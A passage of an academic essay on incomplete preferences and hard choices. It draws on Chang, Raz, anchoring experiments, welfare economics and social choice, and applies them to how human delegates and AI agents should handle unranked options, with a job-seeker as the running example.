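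It is also uncertain whether the power exists. Chang argues that committing cannot be reduced to believing, desiring or intending, and that it involves willing something to be a reason. Someone who does this presupposes that it can work, much as someone who stipulates a word's meaning presupposes that stipulation works. She finds it implausible that a principle independent of the will gives people reasons on condition that they do something with this presupposition. But the presupposition might be false, just as people who pray for rain might be wrong to presuppose that prayer can bring it. In *Do We Have Normative Powers?*, Chang accepts that such powers seem mysterious and argues that norms, human interests and values cannot adequately explain them.

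In *Incommensurability and agency*, Raz (1999) also gives the will a role but doesn't need it to create reasons. He rejects what he calls the rationalist conception of agency, on which people typically take the option they think the strongest reason supports. According to *Beyond Rationalism*, Raz holds that in the typical case no option has the strongest reason behind it. Reasons make several options eligible, the person then chooses one, and reasons alone don't fully explain that choice. On this view, a job-seeker who takes P has not made P better than Q, and could choose Q tomorrow without having changed their mind about either job. Raz therefore gives the person the authority to choose but doesn't need a completion, while Chang's account supports a new comparison for as long as the commitment lasts.

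These accounts differ more sharply over what someone else may do for the person. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang says that a coin toss is always acceptable in itself when options are uncertain, incomparable or vaguely ranked, but never when they are on a par. Yet she also thinks it rational to drift into an option without committing to it, as when someone goes to law school because it is the safest course or would please their parents. If drifting into P is rational, it is hard to see what is wrong with taking P because a coin selected it, at least between two good jobs. Her stronger point is that only the job-seeker, not a coin or an agent, can make the choice express what they stand for.

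### Preferences with an arbitrary origin

People may not know what produced a preference that feels like their own. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products with an average retail price of about $70. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number into a price, said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then stated the most they would pay for it. A random device could make either answer binding, and the rules gave students no reason to misstate their maximum.

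Although the number had nothing to do with the products, students with numbers above the median stated values 57% to 107% higher than the rest. The average values stated by students with numbers in the lowest and highest fifths were as follows.

| Product | Lowest fifth | Highest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
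| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |

But more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above the trackball and the better wine above the ordinary one. They knew which of two similar things they preferred, but not how much money either was worth. The job-seeker is similarly sure that P is better than P-minus but unsure how to trade interesting work against free evenings.

Ariely and his co-authors explain the pattern with a person who would accept any price from $5 to $30 for the ordinary wine and from $10 to $50 for the rare one. If she happens to agree to pay $25 for the ordinary bottle, she must then value the rare one at more than $25. She has ranked one pair arbitrarily and let transitivity settle others, as in the proof of the extension theorem. They point out that someone who remembered all their past choices and respected transitivity would never contradict themselves, so consistency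 is no evidence that the choices came from preferences they already had.

A second experiment tested whether experience would remove the effect. The 132 participants heard an unpleasant 30-second sound. Some were then asked whether they would listen again for 10 cents, others were asked the same about 50 cents, and the rest were given no figure. Over nine trials, they all stated the payment they would need to hear sounds of different lengths. Those who had considered 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, compared with 40 for those who had considered 10 cents and 44 for those given no figure. All the participants knew what the sound was like, so lack of information about it cannot explain the difference.

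Later work has found smaller effects. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis repeated the manipulation for common goods in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*. Collins, in *Replicating anchoring effects*, quotes them as finding "very weak anchoring effects". When other experimenters asked a large sample whether they would sell a bottle of wine at an obviously random price, the price had no detectable influence. Maniadis's meta-analysis of 53 studies of buying and selling prices, in *Anchoring in Economics*, found a moderate overall effect, smaller than in the early studies. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* finds a large effect for anchoring in general, even after correcting for publication bias, but a smaller effect or none for random numbers. Financial incentives made no discernible difference in Maniadis's meta-analysis but were associated with weaker effects in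 *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*.

A random number is therefore probably a poor way to change what people will pay. But the meta-analysis of prices found stronger effects for anchors that were not random and for experiments outside the laboratory. A recruiter who mentions what "most people" accept for long hours is closer to those conditions than to the social security experiment.

Even if a recruiter's remark did fix how the job-seeker trades money against evenings, the resulting preference may still have authority. If there is a hidden fact about which job is better, the job-seeker should discount the preference, because the remark is no guide to that fact. If there is no such fact, the preference cannot be wrong about it. Every way of filling the gap would then be arbitrary in the sense that reasons did not require it, including the commitments that Chang admires. A better test of the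 preference's authority is whether the job-seeker would keep it after learning where it came from. They might stay with P because it was a good choice anyway. They would have more reason to reconsider if the recruiter earned a commission on P, because the recruiter would then have filled the gap for personal gain.

Even if a preference passes this test, it may not be right to apply it to every decision it could settle. A completion could extend the job-seeker's trade-off about one salary to decisions about pensions, holidays and where to live, but the job-seeker did not agree to all of those by agreeing to the first choice.

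### When a delegate may decide

Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed in 2009 that economists should judge what is good for people only from choices that don't depend on irrelevant conditions, such as the order of options on a menu or a number mentioned beforehand. Under their rule, a person unambiguously chooses x over y if they never pick y when x is available, whatever the conditions. This relation is usually incomplete. But Bernheim and Rangel show that if the data cover every finite menu, the relation contains no cycles, so each of these menus has at least one option that no other option on it beats.

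They apply the rule to anchored choices. If an anchor affects how much weight someone gives to one good, a bundle counts as better only if the person would choose it at every weight the anchor can produce. This is the unanimity ordering again, with admissible utilities drawn from observed behaviour. Suppose the job-seeker's choices vary with their mood, as if the first utility had a weight of 0.4 in the evening and 0.6 in the morning. At both weights, P-minus scores lower than P, and R scores lower than P and Q. A delegate can then reject P-minus and R, but cannot choose between P and Q.

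Bernheim and Rangel also allow an analyst to discard choices that the person made under a misunderstanding. That is reasonable if the person misread the contract, but a delegate who discards the evening choices because the person was tired thereby selects P. The rule restrains a delegate only if somebody else can check which choices the delegate discards.

Some delegates have to act where the rule gives no answer. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes three ways for an AI agent to handle a hard choice: hand it to a human, pick arbitrarily, or resolve it by changing its own objectives until it has a preference.

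Wang describes researchers who simulated hundreds of rules for sharing donated livers across the United States. Wider sharing gives the sickest patients a better chance wherever they live, but the organs must travel further. The researchers eliminated any rule that did worse than another on some measures and better on none, and left the choice among the rest to policymakers. The planning software in a self-driving car, by contrast, usually minimises a weighted sum of risk, comfort, progress and other factors. Engineers set the weights using test scenarios, and according to Wang, nobody claims that these weights represent a defensible ethical view of how to distribute risk. A car cannot consult its passengers several times a second, so somebody has to settle the trade-offs in advance. The engineers have this authority because they build the car, but choosing weights that make it drive smoothly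 is a different task from deciding who should bear its risks.

The job-seeker's agent can usually ask, and whether it should depends on what it would learn. Suppose the job-seeker has already decided between P and Q, the agent thinks either answer equally likely, and a point means the same on both utilities. The agent's best guess is P, which leaves the job-seeker 6 points worse off if they wanted Q, an average loss of 3 points. Asking is worthwhile if its drawbacks amount to less than 3 points. If the job-seeker has not decided, there is no answer to learn yet, but asking still gives them the chance to make up their own mind.

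Waiting makes sense when the job-seeker is likely to form a view soon. If they will eventually settle on one of the two utilities, keeping both offers open gives them 10 on the first or 8 on the second. Accepting P now gives them 10 or 2, and accepting Q now gives them 3 or 8, so waiting is at least as good whichever utility they settle on. The agent therefore needs no weights to see that an extension is worth having if it doesn't lower either score. But if the extension lowers each score by a point, to 9 and 7, waiting is worse than accepting P on the first utility and worse than accepting Q on the second. The agent then cannot decide whether to wait without completing part of the preference ordering.

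An AI agent also has to notice that a choice is hard. Wang notes that a system that maximises a single weighted score will always produce a ranking or a tie. A list of undominated options does not identify hard choices either, because an option can be undominated and still clearly worse. Preventing an atrocity and eating a piece of cake are both undominated if the cake scores higher on taste. Wang suggests giving the agent several reward models with slightly different weights and having it act only when they all agree.

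This is a sensible design, but whoever selects the weights decides which questions the agent asks the person. If the models weight the first utility at 0.4 and 0.5, they disagree about P and Q, and the agent asks. If they weight it at 0.5 and 0.6, both choose P, and the agent accepts P without asking. Wang requires the models to reflect permissible trade-offs, so the designers must judge which trade-offs are permissible.

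Arbitrary picking is harder to defend when one system decides for many people. A friend who picks P for one undecided job-seeker does little harm, but a careers service that always picks P for a million of them moves them all towards long hours. In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, Chang says that forcing a ranking on options that are on a par distorts values, and that acting on the distortion at scale becomes misalignment. She wants AI systems to recognise such choices and present them to people. Picking at random would avoid pushing everyone the same way, but Wang notes that it also partly releases the system from accountability, since its internal states no longer explain the choice.

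The remaining option is for the agent to resolve the choice itself. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023) argue that fully autonomous robots cannot exercise the power that Chang describes. Wang thinks no known technology lets AI agents revise their objectives as people do, and worries that building such technology could produce agents whose goals are dangerous or hard to interpret. Even if the technology worked, it would not give the job-seeker what Chang has in mind, because an agent that committed itself to absorbing work would form a preference of its own and leave the job-seeker without one.

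### Asking without creating the answer

If a first answer can shape later ones, a delegate who asks questions may produce the preference they meant to find. A delegate who starts with "Would you give up your evenings for a job you loved?" could get a different answer about P and Q than one who starts with "Would you take a dull job to have your life back?" Each could then collect a consistent set of further answers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard this as normal because they think people construct preferences from reasons and values as needed, which would make the delegate's questions part of the construction.

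One precaution is to ask in several ways and keep only the comparisons that come out the same each time, as Bernheim and Rangel would. This reduces the agent's influence but often leaves some options unranked. Another is to let people say that they cannot rank the options. Wang doubts that this would work in large surveys, because respondents would have to distinguish having no ranking from being indifferent or unsure, which takes careful conceptual work. That doubt seems fair for a questionnaire, but an agent with one client could apply the small-improvement test by asking whether a slightly higher salary would decide the choice.

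A delegate can also tell the client that a preference is new. If the client has said that they prefer P to Q, the delegate might be entitled to accept P, but if the client only leaned towards P when the delegate described it in a particular way, the delegate is entitled to ask again before turning down Q.

### A group

Whoever fills a gap in a group's preference ordering favours some members' values over others'. Iason Gabriel argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that AI designers should look for principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair, without first establishing which moral theory is true. He considers three ways to find them. Designers could rely on values that different moral traditions already share, such as human rights. They could ask what principles people would choose if they didn't know their own position in society. Or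 they could combine people's views by voting or a similar procedure.

Shared values do not fill gaps, since a principle that everyone accepts adds nothing where people disagree. Choosing in ignorance of one's position can fill them, but the result depends on how people should choose in that situation. Suppose the two columns of the job table are two partners' scores on a common scale, and each partner imagines not knowing which of the two they are. Harsanyi thought people in this position should treat every place in society as equally likely, which means choosing the highest average score, here P. John Rawls, who made the device famous, thought they should protect whoever does worst. Applied directly to these scores, that gives R. Both procedures treat the partners alike, so fairness between them does not decide which procedure to use.

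Voting requires a decision about who votes. The two partners' votes tie on every unranked pair, so whether their teenage daughter gets a vote could determine where the family lives. The partners can't settle this fairly by a vote, because they would first have to decide whether she can vote on it. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. A common answer is to include everyone the decision affects, but who is affected depends on which option is chosen. The daughter may be greatly affected if the family moves and she has to change schools, but not if it stays.

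Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argued in 2024 that AI developers should use social choice theory, which studies rules for combining individual views, to decide whose feedback to collect, in what form, and how to combine it. These are usually separate decisions. A company might survey a carefully chosen sample of the public but combine the answers in a way that ignores minorities, or it might apply a good voting rule to the views of a few hundred paid raters.

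In a public process described in a 2024 paper, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 American adults to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. The organisers trained a model on the principles that had broad support across different opinion groups, and left out proposals that divided the participants. The resulting principles have a better claim to represent those people than a list written inside one company. But the organisers still chose the country, the voting platform and the threshold for agreement, and the process left the most divisive questions undecided.

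When members' preferences are incomplete, no rule can always give a complete social ranking and meet all the usual conditions for fairness, including independence of irrelevant alternatives. *Partial Utilitarianism* (Danan, 2022) shows that the conflict remains under a weaker version of that condition, which relative utilitarianism satisfies when members' preferences are complete.

Danan suggests deciding in two stages. The group first accepts any comparison that holds for every acceptable weighting of its members and every admissible utility. If this leaves two options unranked, the group compares their worst cases. Suppose one partner values a move at exactly 5, the other is unsure but places its value between 2 and 6, and both value staying at 4. They agree that each partner should get between 40% and 60% of the weight. The value of moving then ranges from 3.2 to 5.6. Because this range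 includes values above and below 4, the first stage doesn't rank moving against staying. In the second stage, they compare 3.2 with 4 and decide to stay.

A more general version of the rule takes a weighted average of the worst and best cases. Under this version, the couple should move if they give the worst case less than two-thirds of the weight. Because the method has two stages, they can see which comparisons have unanimous support and which come only from the fallback. They still have to agree on the range of weights and how cautious to be, and each partner can work out which setting favours them.

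### Designers of AI systems

Designers often settle these questions by choosing how to represent what people want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that using a single utility function assumes a person can always weigh their values against each other. Their example is someone choosing between staying in a democratic country at serious risk of poverty and moving to a wealthier one without political freedom. A utility function will rank the two options even if the person cannot. It also omits why one option is better, so a system that knows only that the job-seeker prefers P to P-minus has little basis for predicting the job-seeker's view of a very different job.

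Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modeling human decisions in three steps. A person first evaluates the options under separate concepts, such as how interesting or how secure a job is. The person then weighs these evaluations against each other as far as possible, which may leave some options unranked, and finally decides. Reward functions remain suitable for narrow tasks where people are willing to make the trade-offs. For a general assistant, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead recommend targeting the standards of a good assistant, which the people concerned should negotiate. Different systems would have different standards.

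In the example of the four jobs, a good careers assistant would presumably explain the difference between P and Q, point out that P-minus is worse than P, and leave the choice to the job-seeker. The assistant's role determines who decides, and nobody has to complete the ordering first. This also fits Chang's view that the choice should remain with the person.

Defenders of preference-based methods can reasonably reply that norms have gaps too. A good assistant is helpful, honest and discreet, and these qualities can conflict. If the job-seeker's partner, who shares the account, asks the assistant whether the job-seeker is considering a move abroad, someone has to decide how to weigh discretion against helpfulness. Writing the trade-off as a utility function at least lets other people inspect and debate it. Negotiated standards may also override what a particular user wants, and appealing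 to that user's own preferences offers some protection against this.

Preference-based methods also do not have to impose one set of values on everybody. In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell says that nobody he knows of in the field believes in a single universal set of human values to put into machines. He proposes machines that remain uncertain about what people want and learn it from their behaviour. This uncertainty gives them a reason to ask before acting. Designers can also use several utilities or a range of values instead of one number. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves recommend such representations, and accept that reward and utility functions are useful partly because they are compact. A long list of comparisons would give little guidance in a new situation.

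The reply refutes the claim that preference-based methods must ignore gaps, but being uncertain about someone's utility is different from recognising that they have no settled one. Wang makes this point about robust optimisation, which guards against errors in the weights and so assumes that correct weights exist. A machine built on that assumption would treat the job-seeker's indecision as missing data. It might keep asking until it got an answer, then record that answer as a preference the job-seeker already had, even though its own questions had helped to create it. Designers can avoid this and still start from preferences, provided the system can represent "no preference yet" and has a rule for handling it.

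### Who chooses the method?

Each of these candidates needs a method, and preferences about methods can be as incomplete as preferences about jobs. Suppose the job-seeker cannot decide among three rules: adding the scores in the original table, which selects P; multiplying them, which selects Q; and comparing the jobs' worst scores, which selects R. They might try to choose by applying each rule to all three rules, giving each rule the scores of the job it selects.

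| Rule applied | Result for adding | Result for multiplying | Result for worst score | Rule selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding | 12 | 11 | 8 | Adding |
| Multiplying | 20 | 24 | 16 | Multiplying |
| Worst score | 2 | 3 | 4 | Worst score |

If each rule selects itself, the job-seeker still cannot choose between them, and some rules do not even select themselves. For example, adding scores after range normalisation selects P from the four jobs. But the choice between rules is only among their results, P, Q and R, and with P-minus removed, the same rule ties P with Q. Semih Koray proved in 2000 that this kind of failure is widespread in voting. With at least three options, dictatorships are the only voting rules that respect unanimity, treat all options alike and always select themselves over rival rules.

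Moving up another level does not help, because the job-seeker would then need a way to choose among the methods at that level. At some point a person or group has to adopt a method without deriving it from another one.

A fixed default is the simplest way to stop. Armstrong's procedure uses one when the designer supplies a weight that the person's own meta-preferences leave open. Somebody still has to pick the default, and it matters when they do. If two partners agree, before they know what jobs will come up, to settle any deadlock with a coin toss, neither can tailor the rule to get a particular job. But a firm that sets the default after seeing which one sells more of its products can choose it for that reason. Even a default chosen in good faith can suit most people and serve a few of them badly, so anyone subject to it needs a way to opt out.

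Letting the person choose now stops the regress more directly. A job-seeker who says "I'll take P" doesn't need a theory of why their choice counts, or a complete ranking of the other jobs. This works well for one person choosing among options they understand. It is less reliable when the answer depends on how the question was asked, and it doesn't resolve a disagreement between two partners.

Partners can instead agree on a procedure, as people who disagree about outcomes often do. Agreement has a moral advantage over the other solutions because nobody has imposed the method on those who accepted it. But once the partners know that adding selects job P and multiplying selects job Q, their disagreement about the jobs becomes a disagreement about which method to use, so they are more likely to agree before the offers arrive. For a public system, the parties to the agreement can never include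 everyone, which again raises the boundary problem of who gets a say.

Getting the method right matters less when the choice can be reversed. The job-seeker can ask for a trial period, and a developer can set a date for reviewing a model's principles. Yudkowsky relied on something similar when he required only that his starting procedure be good enough to find out what people wanted to replace it with. But living with a decision can change how people judge it. After a year, the job-seeker may be glad to have taken whichever job they chose, P or Q. A review will therefore catch choices that people regret, but it will not show that another choice would have been worse.

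The best combination depends on who bears the consequences. One person choosing for themselves can rely on their current judgment and ask for a trial period if possible. People who must live under a shared rule have more reason to agree on it early and review it later. The review can cover the rule even when individual decisions are final. Nobody can take back a transplanted liver, but the people who set the allocation policy can change it for patients still waiting, after hearing from those the old policy ranked low.
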